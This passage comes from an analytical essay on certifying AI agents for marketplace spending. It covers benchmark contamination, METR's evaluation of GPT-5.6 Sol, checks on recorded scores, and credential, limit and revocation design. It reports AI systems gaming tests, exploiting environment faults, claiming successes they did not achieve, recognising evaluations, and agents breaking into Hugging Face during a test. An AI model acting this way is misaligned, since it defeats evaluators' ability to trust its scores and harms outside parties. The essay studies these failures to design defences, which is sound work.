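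Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The Decoder quoted Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the set whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still adapt its model to the benchmark by testing many versions on the same problems during development and keeping every change that raises the score. Several commenters on the post raised this concern. A written agreement would be easier to enforce than a verbal one, but an outsider would still struggle to find out how a company had used the problems internally.

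In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed, according to Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (2025). OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed, so the lower score doesn't prove that the 25% claim was dishonest. But a customer who chose o3 because of that claim would have been relying on a different version's result. A marketplace would have the same problem if a manufacturer replaced its purchasing agent after the trial.

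The 50 reserved problems could expose heavy cheating but not a modest advantage. A model with a true success rate of 25% would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set that small, so five points of inflation could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI would also have the text of these problems and could try to solve them itself, so they are a weaker check than problems the company has never seen.

Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong official answer takes a point away from a model that solves the problem correctly, and could give a point to one that has learned the official answer. A certifier that keeps its trial secret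 needs outside reviewers who can inspect the questions in confidence, or it may not discover such errors for years.

### One test, three grading rules

A certifier also has to decide what to do when an agent gets the right result by forbidden means. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup.

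| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. A few long tasks therefore have a large effect on the estimate, and METR had no usable results for several of them after discarding the attempts that involved cheating. METR believes the model isn't far ahead of its competitors, but bases that judgement on other benchmark scores and the general trend.

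Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed. If cheating counts as a success, the score measures whether the model can get the required output by any means. Cheating is worse than an honest failure for the purchasing agent's marketplace, because an agent that fails to find a supplier costs the marketplace little, while one that gets around the payment rules could cost it $10,000. A certifier should therefore report the number of cheating attempts alongside the score.

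All three rules depend on METR detecting the cheating. A cheating attempt that METR missed counts as a success in every row, so even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason two honest certifiers could get different results.

METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it than in real use. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

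METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much control a developer can have over an outside test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, and it describes the cheating frankly. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

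### Checking a score after the test

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) presents four checks for scores that a benchmark has already recorded. Three use the saved output and the record of the agent's actions, and the fourth requires new runs. The researchers, who work for the company Centific, tried the checks with five models on each of two benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

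| Check | What the researchers do | Passes that fail, of 84 on Agents' Last Exam | Passes that fail, of 180 on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | Run the benchmark's grader again on the saved output | 34 | 24 |
| Source of the answer | Trace the answer to a calculation or to information the agent had | 31 | 19 |
| Honesty | Compare the agent's claim of success with the new grading | 7 | 12 |
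| Stability | Run the task five times and compare the results | 20 | 68 |

Some passes failed more than one check. On Agents' Last Exam, only 19 of the 84 passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks, compared with 76 of the 180 (42.2%) on Terminal-Bench. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest cheating rate METR has recorded, only two of 18 passes on Agents' Last Exam and two of 19 on Terminal-Bench cleared all four. Twelve of its 18 passes on Agents' Last Exam failed the check on the source of the answer. The samples for each model are too small for a reliable ranking, but GPT-5.6 Sol's weak result is consistent with what METR found.

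More than three-quarters of the passes on Agents' Last Exam failed the checks, but not all of those were fake. A pass also fails if the researchers can't run the grader again, which explains about ten of the 34 grading failures. The stability rule rejects honest passes too. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of repeating a first success four times in a row, so the rule would reject more than half of its honest passes. That may be appropriate for large payments, but the rule tests for consistency rather than cheating.

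The stability check can give different results when it is repeated. Sediqin and colleagues report that in one set of repeated runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25% of 87 tasks. In a second set, which used 50 of the same tasks, its results varied on 46%. They acknowledge that five runs are a small sample. A certifier that withdrew a credential after one unstable set of runs could penalize an agent for bad luck.

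The check on the source of answers is harder to automate because it requires judging whether the agent did the work. Sediqin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 for unclear cases and required a majority of three votes. They also read the records behind all 63 adverse verdicts for two models on Agents' Last Exam and agreed with every one. An adverse verdict means that the answer has no visible origin, not that the agent intended to cheat. Most of the overall result doesn't depend on the AI judge, since the grading and stability checks alone reject 50 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of 180 on Terminal-Bench.

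The researchers also planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean. The check flagged 36 of the 38 planted answers that had no visible source. It flagged only 2 of the 45 that a program in the run had written out, because those looked like the result of a calculation, so it is much less likely to catch fabrication disguised this way.

These checks would tell a certifier more about the purchasing agent than repeating the same trial would. The agent might score 93 again, but the record could show that it chose a supplier without comparing prices. The certifier would need the full record of each run, so before the trial begins, it would have to require the manufacturer to keep one.

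Even then, the certifier could miss private attempts, because its checks start from a score someone chose to submit. The checks can also miss contamination in programming tasks, because a fix the model memorized in training is real, working code. A memorized fix may even look unusually reliable, since the model can reproduce it on every run.

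## A credential scheme built to withstand both attacks

Checks on saved test records can catch some inflated scores, but they don't protect against a stolen signing key or a holder that starts cheating after it qualifies. A marketplace that wants protection from both attacks has to combine several measures. For the purchasing agent, the marketplace must decide what the credential claims, who examines the agent, what evidence counts, how the spending limit rises, and how to withdraw trust. Nobody has tested such a scheme in full. A field trial supports one part, but other parts have little support beyond reasoning. The prices in the example are hypothetical.

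### What the credential claims

The purchasing agent's credential should use the narrower wording, which reports results without certifying that the agent is fit to spend $10,000. It would identify the exact version of the agent, the trial it took and its score. It would also give the number of clean orders and the number of suppliers and kinds of goods they covered. The marketplace would publish a table that converts these facts into a spending limit.

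This makes one kind of maturity gaming visible, because 500 orders for screws from a single supplier would no longer look like 500 varied purchases. It also helps against a corrupt certifier, since a second examiner can check every item in the credential.

The same evidence can reasonably lead to different limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes software that adjusts what an agent may do as the evidence about it changes. In one test with a simulated trading agent, the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. One set of rules cut the maximum order to $1,000 and stopped live trading. Another set, given the same evidence, still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. If a certifier wrote the limit into the credential, it would be choosing how strict to be for every marketplace.

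Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, prefers to put the verdict in the certificate. The proposal covers high-risk AI in places such as hospitals and ports. Its certificate would state whether the system is approved and list the permitted use, any conditions, the expiry date and a fingerprint of the evidence file. A hospital without AI specialists can act on a verdict much more easily than on a list of test results. A marketplace that handles thousands of agents has the resources to write its own table, and smaller buyers could copy it. The main drawback for an honest manufacturer is that two marketplaces may give the same agent different limits.

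### Who examines the agent

To guard against corruption, the marketplace should pay certifiers from a common fund, assign them to applicants at random and recheck a fifth of their examinations. This part of the scheme has the best evidence, since a similar arrangement cut false pollution reports in Gujarat by about 80%, though nobody knows whether it would work as well for software. Honest applicants would pay about a fifth more and couldn't keep a certifier that already knows their systems.

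For the highest limit, the marketplace could also require signatures from two certifiers, which helps against a stolen key. Suppose each certifier wrongly passes 5% of bad applicants. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of bad applicants, one-twentieth as many as a single certifier would.

But suppose both certifiers get the agent's purchase logs from the same company, and there is a 2% chance that this company misleads them both. The share of bad applicants that pass is then

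0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 2.2%.

A single certifier using the same company would pass 6.9% of bad applicants, so adding the second makes the scheme about three times as safe rather than 20 times. If the shared risk were above roughly 4%, two certifiers would be less than twice as safe as one. Adding a third would barely help, since 2.0% would still get through. Giving the two certifiers separate sources of evidence would be far better. If each source had its own 2% risk, only about 0.5% of bad applicants would pass.

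Separate sources of evidence are harder to arrange than separate certifiers. Shajari warns that sources that look separate can share infrastructure, administrators, data or weaknesses. One solution is for the first certifier to run the trial while the second asks suppliers to confirm the orders and checks the agent's computing bills. But a fault visible only in the trial would then have one chance of being found instead of two, which makes the repeat examinations more important.

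Two certifiers also reject more honest applicants than one would. If each wrongly fails 5% of good agents, nearly 10% will fail at least one examination. A manufacturer whose agent fails should be able to try again with new test cases, provided the credential lists every attempt.

### What evidence counts

An order should count towards the agent's record only if the supplier confirms it, and the record should cover every copy of the agent that the manufacturer runs. For the trial, the manufacturer has to commit to one version of the agent before the certifier draws the test cases. These rules make it harder to forge logs, hide failed copies or prepare for the exact test cases. Only the rule about test cases has a mathematical proof. Requiring suppliers to confirm orders is sensible because a forger would need their help, but it is untested.

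Saparning devotes a chapter to applicants and auditors who cheat. The proposal scores an AI system on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The system must reach a threshold on each, so a strong score in one area can't offset a weak score in another. The purchasing agent needs the same rule, because skill at routine orders shouldn't make up for paying fake suppliers.

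Saparning's formula would need correcting before anyone used it. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but the proposal approves systems whose scores are high enough, which taken literally would favour dangerous systems. Saparning presumably intends a high score to mean a system is safe, since elsewhere in the proposal a falling risk score leads to suspension.

For safety-critical uses, Saparning also requires the lower end of each score's confidence interval to clear the threshold. If the purchasing agent handles 93% of 500 cases correctly, it passes because the lower end of the 95% interval is just over 90%, but the same percentage on 100 cases fails because the lower end drops to about 86%. The rule makes lucky passes less likely, but an honest applicant has to pay for a longer trial.

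Saparning's other answer to gaming is to let regulators raise the thresholds once they notice it. This could easily backfire. Suppose an honest agent scores 93 and a worse one scores 98 because its developer trained it for the test. Raising the pass mark from 90 to 95 would fail the honest agent and pass the other. Replacing the test would be more useful than raising its pass mark.

To counter forged evidence, the chapter proposes recording a hash of every document and putting signed records in public logs. Saparning says a hash mismatch would expose a fake audit, but it would expose only changes made after someone registered the audit. An audit that was false from the start would match its own hash. The proposed scheme also checks that every required type of document is present, which prevents an applicant from leaving out its logs but not from submitting incomplete ones. Saparning reports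 no tests of these defences.

Genuine evidence can also stop being relevant. Shajari separates evidence that is valid, meaning authentic and unexpired, from evidence that applies to the present situation. If the manufacturer replaces the agent's model, the old trial result is still valid but describes a different agent. The marketplace should then return the agent to human approval until somebody examines the new version. Shajari acknowledges that this distinction doesn't cover an agent that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

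### How the spending limit rises

Three published designs set rules for giving an agent more freedom, but none includes a test of whether those rules promote the right agents.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent separately for each skill. The agent first only observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then produces work that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring. After the first stage, promotion depends on how often a person has to correct the agent. For a group, or window, of outputs W, the correction rate is

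ρ(W) = corrected outputs / all outputs.

To be promoted, an agent must have a correction rate that is below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the agent's outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person must then approve the promotion. Demotion is automatic if the correction rate gets too high or the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

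The requirement to improve prevents the promotion of an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because its number of corrections can't fall below zero. A manufacturer could get around this by having its agent make a few deliberate mistakes early on. The purchasing agent's rule should therefore require a low error rate without requiring improvement.

A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend occasionally planting errors to check. If a reviewer corrects 2% of the agent's orders but finds only 10 of 20 planted errors, the real error rate is probably nearer 4%. Their small pilot measured the quality of an assistant's answers, as scored by an AI judge, and didn't test any of this.

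Shajari leaves the exact conditions for promotion to whoever relies on the agent. These can include a minimum period of observation, evidence from several sources, tests under unusual conditions, no critical violations, and limits that rise in stages. The agent can't judge its own evidence. Any change that permits even one new kind of request counts as a promotion, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid scrutiny by offering to lower its agent's order limit in return for access to a new category of goods. Shajari's tests covered an agent losing authority and regaining it, but not earning more than it had at the start.

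*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes a third rule. The rule scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and sorts agents into four tiers.

| | Weber and Taneja | Shajari | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rises | One skill at a time | Separate limits on actions, amounts and autonomy | One tier for the whole agent |
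| Evidence for a rise | A low and falling correction rate | Conditions set by the relying party | A high enough score throughout 50 actions |
| Human approval for a rise | Required | Optional | Not mentioned |
| Demotion | Automatic | Can be faster than promotion | Immediate |
| Protection against rapid switching | New approval for each return | Waiting periods | A five-point gap between the marks for rising and falling |

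Fifty actions are too few to justify a large spending limit. An agent that made no errors in all 50 could still have a failure rate of up to 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The AWS score is also an average, in which accuracy counts for a quarter and only safety has its own minimum. An agent with full marks for everything else could enter the third tier, "Trusted", with an accuracy score of 4 out of 100. Such an agent is unlikely to exist, but the example shows why each important quality needs its own minimum.

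AWS does have a useful method for checking agents at work. It mixes test cases with known correct behaviour into a small share of ordinary traffic, so an agent can't just behave well until its examination ends. The marketplace could likewise send occasional offers from invented suppliers, provided the agent can't tell them from real ones.

A sensible rule for the purchasing agent would combine parts of all three designs. The limit would rise separately for each kind of goods, after a set number of confirmed orders that included new suppliers. Hidden checks would continue throughout. A marketplace employee would approve each rise, because the manufacturer's own staff have an interest in saying yes.

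The steps also have to be small enough that misuse doesn't pay. A limit on each order isn't sufficient, because a dishonest agent can place many orders. The marketplace should also cap what the agent spends per day without human approval. The most it can then lose is

exposure = daily cap × days until revocation takes effect.

As with any camouflage attack, misuse is unprofitable if this exposure is less than the cost of the record plus the expected penalty. Suppose revocation takes one day, each clean order again costs $5, and the only penalty is a deposit that the manufacturer forfeits if the marketplace proves fraud. The table gives the deposit at which a fraudster breaks even.

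| Daily cap | Clean orders so far | Cost of the record | Deposit if 20% of frauds are proved | Deposit if 80% are proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | $500 | $2,500 | $625 |
| $3,000 | 300 | $1,500 | $7,500 | $1,875 |
| $10,000 | 600 | $3,000 | $35,000 | $8,750 |

Better proof reduces the deposit by three-quarters, so complete records and confirmations from suppliers may be cheaper for everyone than large deposits. The cap has to cover all of a manufacturer's agents together, because otherwise the manufacturer could run ten certified copies and steal $100,000 in a day. The marketplace also has to prevent an agent with a low limit from passing its orders to one with a high limit. AWS does this by applying the lowest tier of any agent involved.

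Small steps limit the damage from agents that turn bad early, and they spare newcomers the largest deposit. They don't stop a patient fraudster, who can wait for the $10,000 cap, so the deposit at that level has to be large enough to deter fraud by itself. Deposits don't deter a thief who takes over an honest manufacturer's account, because somebody else loses the money. Only the cap and fast revocation help against that thief.

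### How trust is withdrawn

At $10,000 a day, a 41-day delay in revocation, like DigiNotar's, would expose the marketplace to a loss of $410,000.

The delay includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and inform everyone who relies on the credential. Technical proposals mostly speed up the last stage. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) describes a directory for AI agents with credentials that last less than five minutes, and says that revocation would take less than a second. Even revocation that fast would have saved almost none of DigiNotar's 41 days, because the company didn't know the Google certificate existed.

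Very fast revocation also reduces the exposure less than the formula predicts. Five minutes is 1/288 of a day, so the formula gives an exposure of about $35. But the agent can spend its whole $10,000 in one order during those five minutes. The exposure can't fall below the largest order the agent can place alone.

Credentials that last five minutes also create a new risk. The certifier has to sign at least 288 of them a day for each agent, so its signing key must always be active, a weakness the intruder at DigiNotar exploited. A safer arrangement would use two keys. The certifier would keep one offline except when it signs the yearly credential. The other would sign a short daily statement that the credential is still valid, but couldn't create a credential or raise a limit. Someone who stole the second key could make a revoked credential appear valid, but couldn't certify a new agent.

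The daily statement also limits the damage when a revocation notice doesn't arrive. At $10,000 a day, a marketplace that relied only on the yearly credential could lose up to $3.65 million before the credential expired. With daily statements, the loss would be around $10,000, as long as the certifier stopped issuing them. Honest manufacturers would be inconvenienced when the certifier's computers were down, because without a daily statement their agents would need human approval for orders until service returned.

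Orders already in progress need separate treatment. Shajari cites a warning from OWASP, a software-security organisation, about a purchasing agent that keeps using an old spending limit after the user lowers it. In Shajari's design, each change of authority gets a new version number, and the software refuses orders that carry an old number. In a test, it rejected an outdated order before it reached a simulated broker. The software couldn't have recalled an order that an outside supplier had already accepted.

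Easier revocation is also easier to abuse. Saparning would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each withdraw an authorisation, so one slow or corrupt party would be less likely to keep a dangerous system in use. But if each has a 1% chance per year of revoking a good credential through error, pressure or a break-in, an honest holder has about a 3% chance per year of losing it.

Shajari calls a deliberate attempt to remove an agent's authority an "authority-denial attack", and suggests treating strong evidence differently from ambiguous reports. For the purchasing agent, a mismatch with the examined version would stop all unapproved spending at once. A supplier's complaint would only lower the cap to $1,000 for 48 hours. Permanent revocation would need a second authority's agreement, and the manufacturer could appeal. A rival could still file a new complaint every two days,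 so the marketplace shouldn't lower the cap twice on the same evidence. Shajari hasn't tested how well such measures resist an attacker.

False alarms will be common even without attackers. In the earlier example of a market with ten attackers among 1,000 agents, the detector caught nine of them but also flagged about 20 honest agents. If each 48-hour reduction requires staff to approve 20 orders at $15 each, the false alarms cost $6,000 in total, which is easily worth paying to stop nine frauds of $10,000 each. If every alarm led to a new examination at $12,000, the false alarms alone would cost $240,000, so automatic demotion is reasonable only if it is cheap to reverse.

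### Expense, small developers and secrecy

The scheme could easily cost more than it saves. If an examination costs $10,000 and repeat examinations add a fifth to that, the manufacturer pays $12,000 a year, not counting any second certifier. At $15 per human approval, the credential pays for itself only if it replaces at least 800 approvals a year. A manufacturer that places 50 large orders a year should keep a person in charge of them.

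The marketplace can reduce this cost by waiving the trial for the lower caps. A record of confirmed orders and a modest deposit would be enough for a cap of $1,000 or $3,000 a day, since even a badly designed agent couldn't lose much before somebody stopped it. The marketplace could also charge fees in proportion to the cap, so large users would pay most of the fund's costs.

Small developers still have reason to worry. Saparning describes certification as a "strategic moat" and lists network effects, regulatory lock-in and economic rents among its results. The proposal treats these as advantages for whoever runs the system, but they mean high fees and few alternatives for a new developer. Allowing several approved certifiers to issue the same credential would limit the operator's power, and assigning developers to certifiers at random would keep the certifiers from competing by being lenient.

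Deposits are another barrier for small firms. An insurer could provide the deposit for a yearly premium, and would then have its own reason to check the agent. But if the insurer bears the whole loss, the manufacturer has little to fear from committing fraud, so the manufacturer should have to pay part of it.

Applicants may also object that outside examiners will see their suppliers, prices and software. Those details don't need to be public. The log could show the score, the number of attempts and a hash of the evidence file, while the second examiner inspects the full file in confidence. This would keep the details from competitors, but the public would have to trust the second examiner, so that examiner shouldn't depend on the first one for work.

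The certifier needs to keep test questions secret only until the trial is over. Since it shouldn't use the same questions again, it can publish them afterwards and let outsiders look for mistakes. Developers would then learn what kinds of fraud the certifier tests for, so new trials would have to include kinds that no earlier trial had used.

Checking a credential can also reveal information. If the marketplace asks the certifier about the agent before every order, the certifier learns when and how often the manufacturer buys. Raskar and colleagues propose letting users look up an agent's details through a third party that hides who is asking, which would add a delay of 30 to 60 milliseconds. With the daily statement, the agent can carry the proof itself, so the certifier learns only that the agent is still in use.
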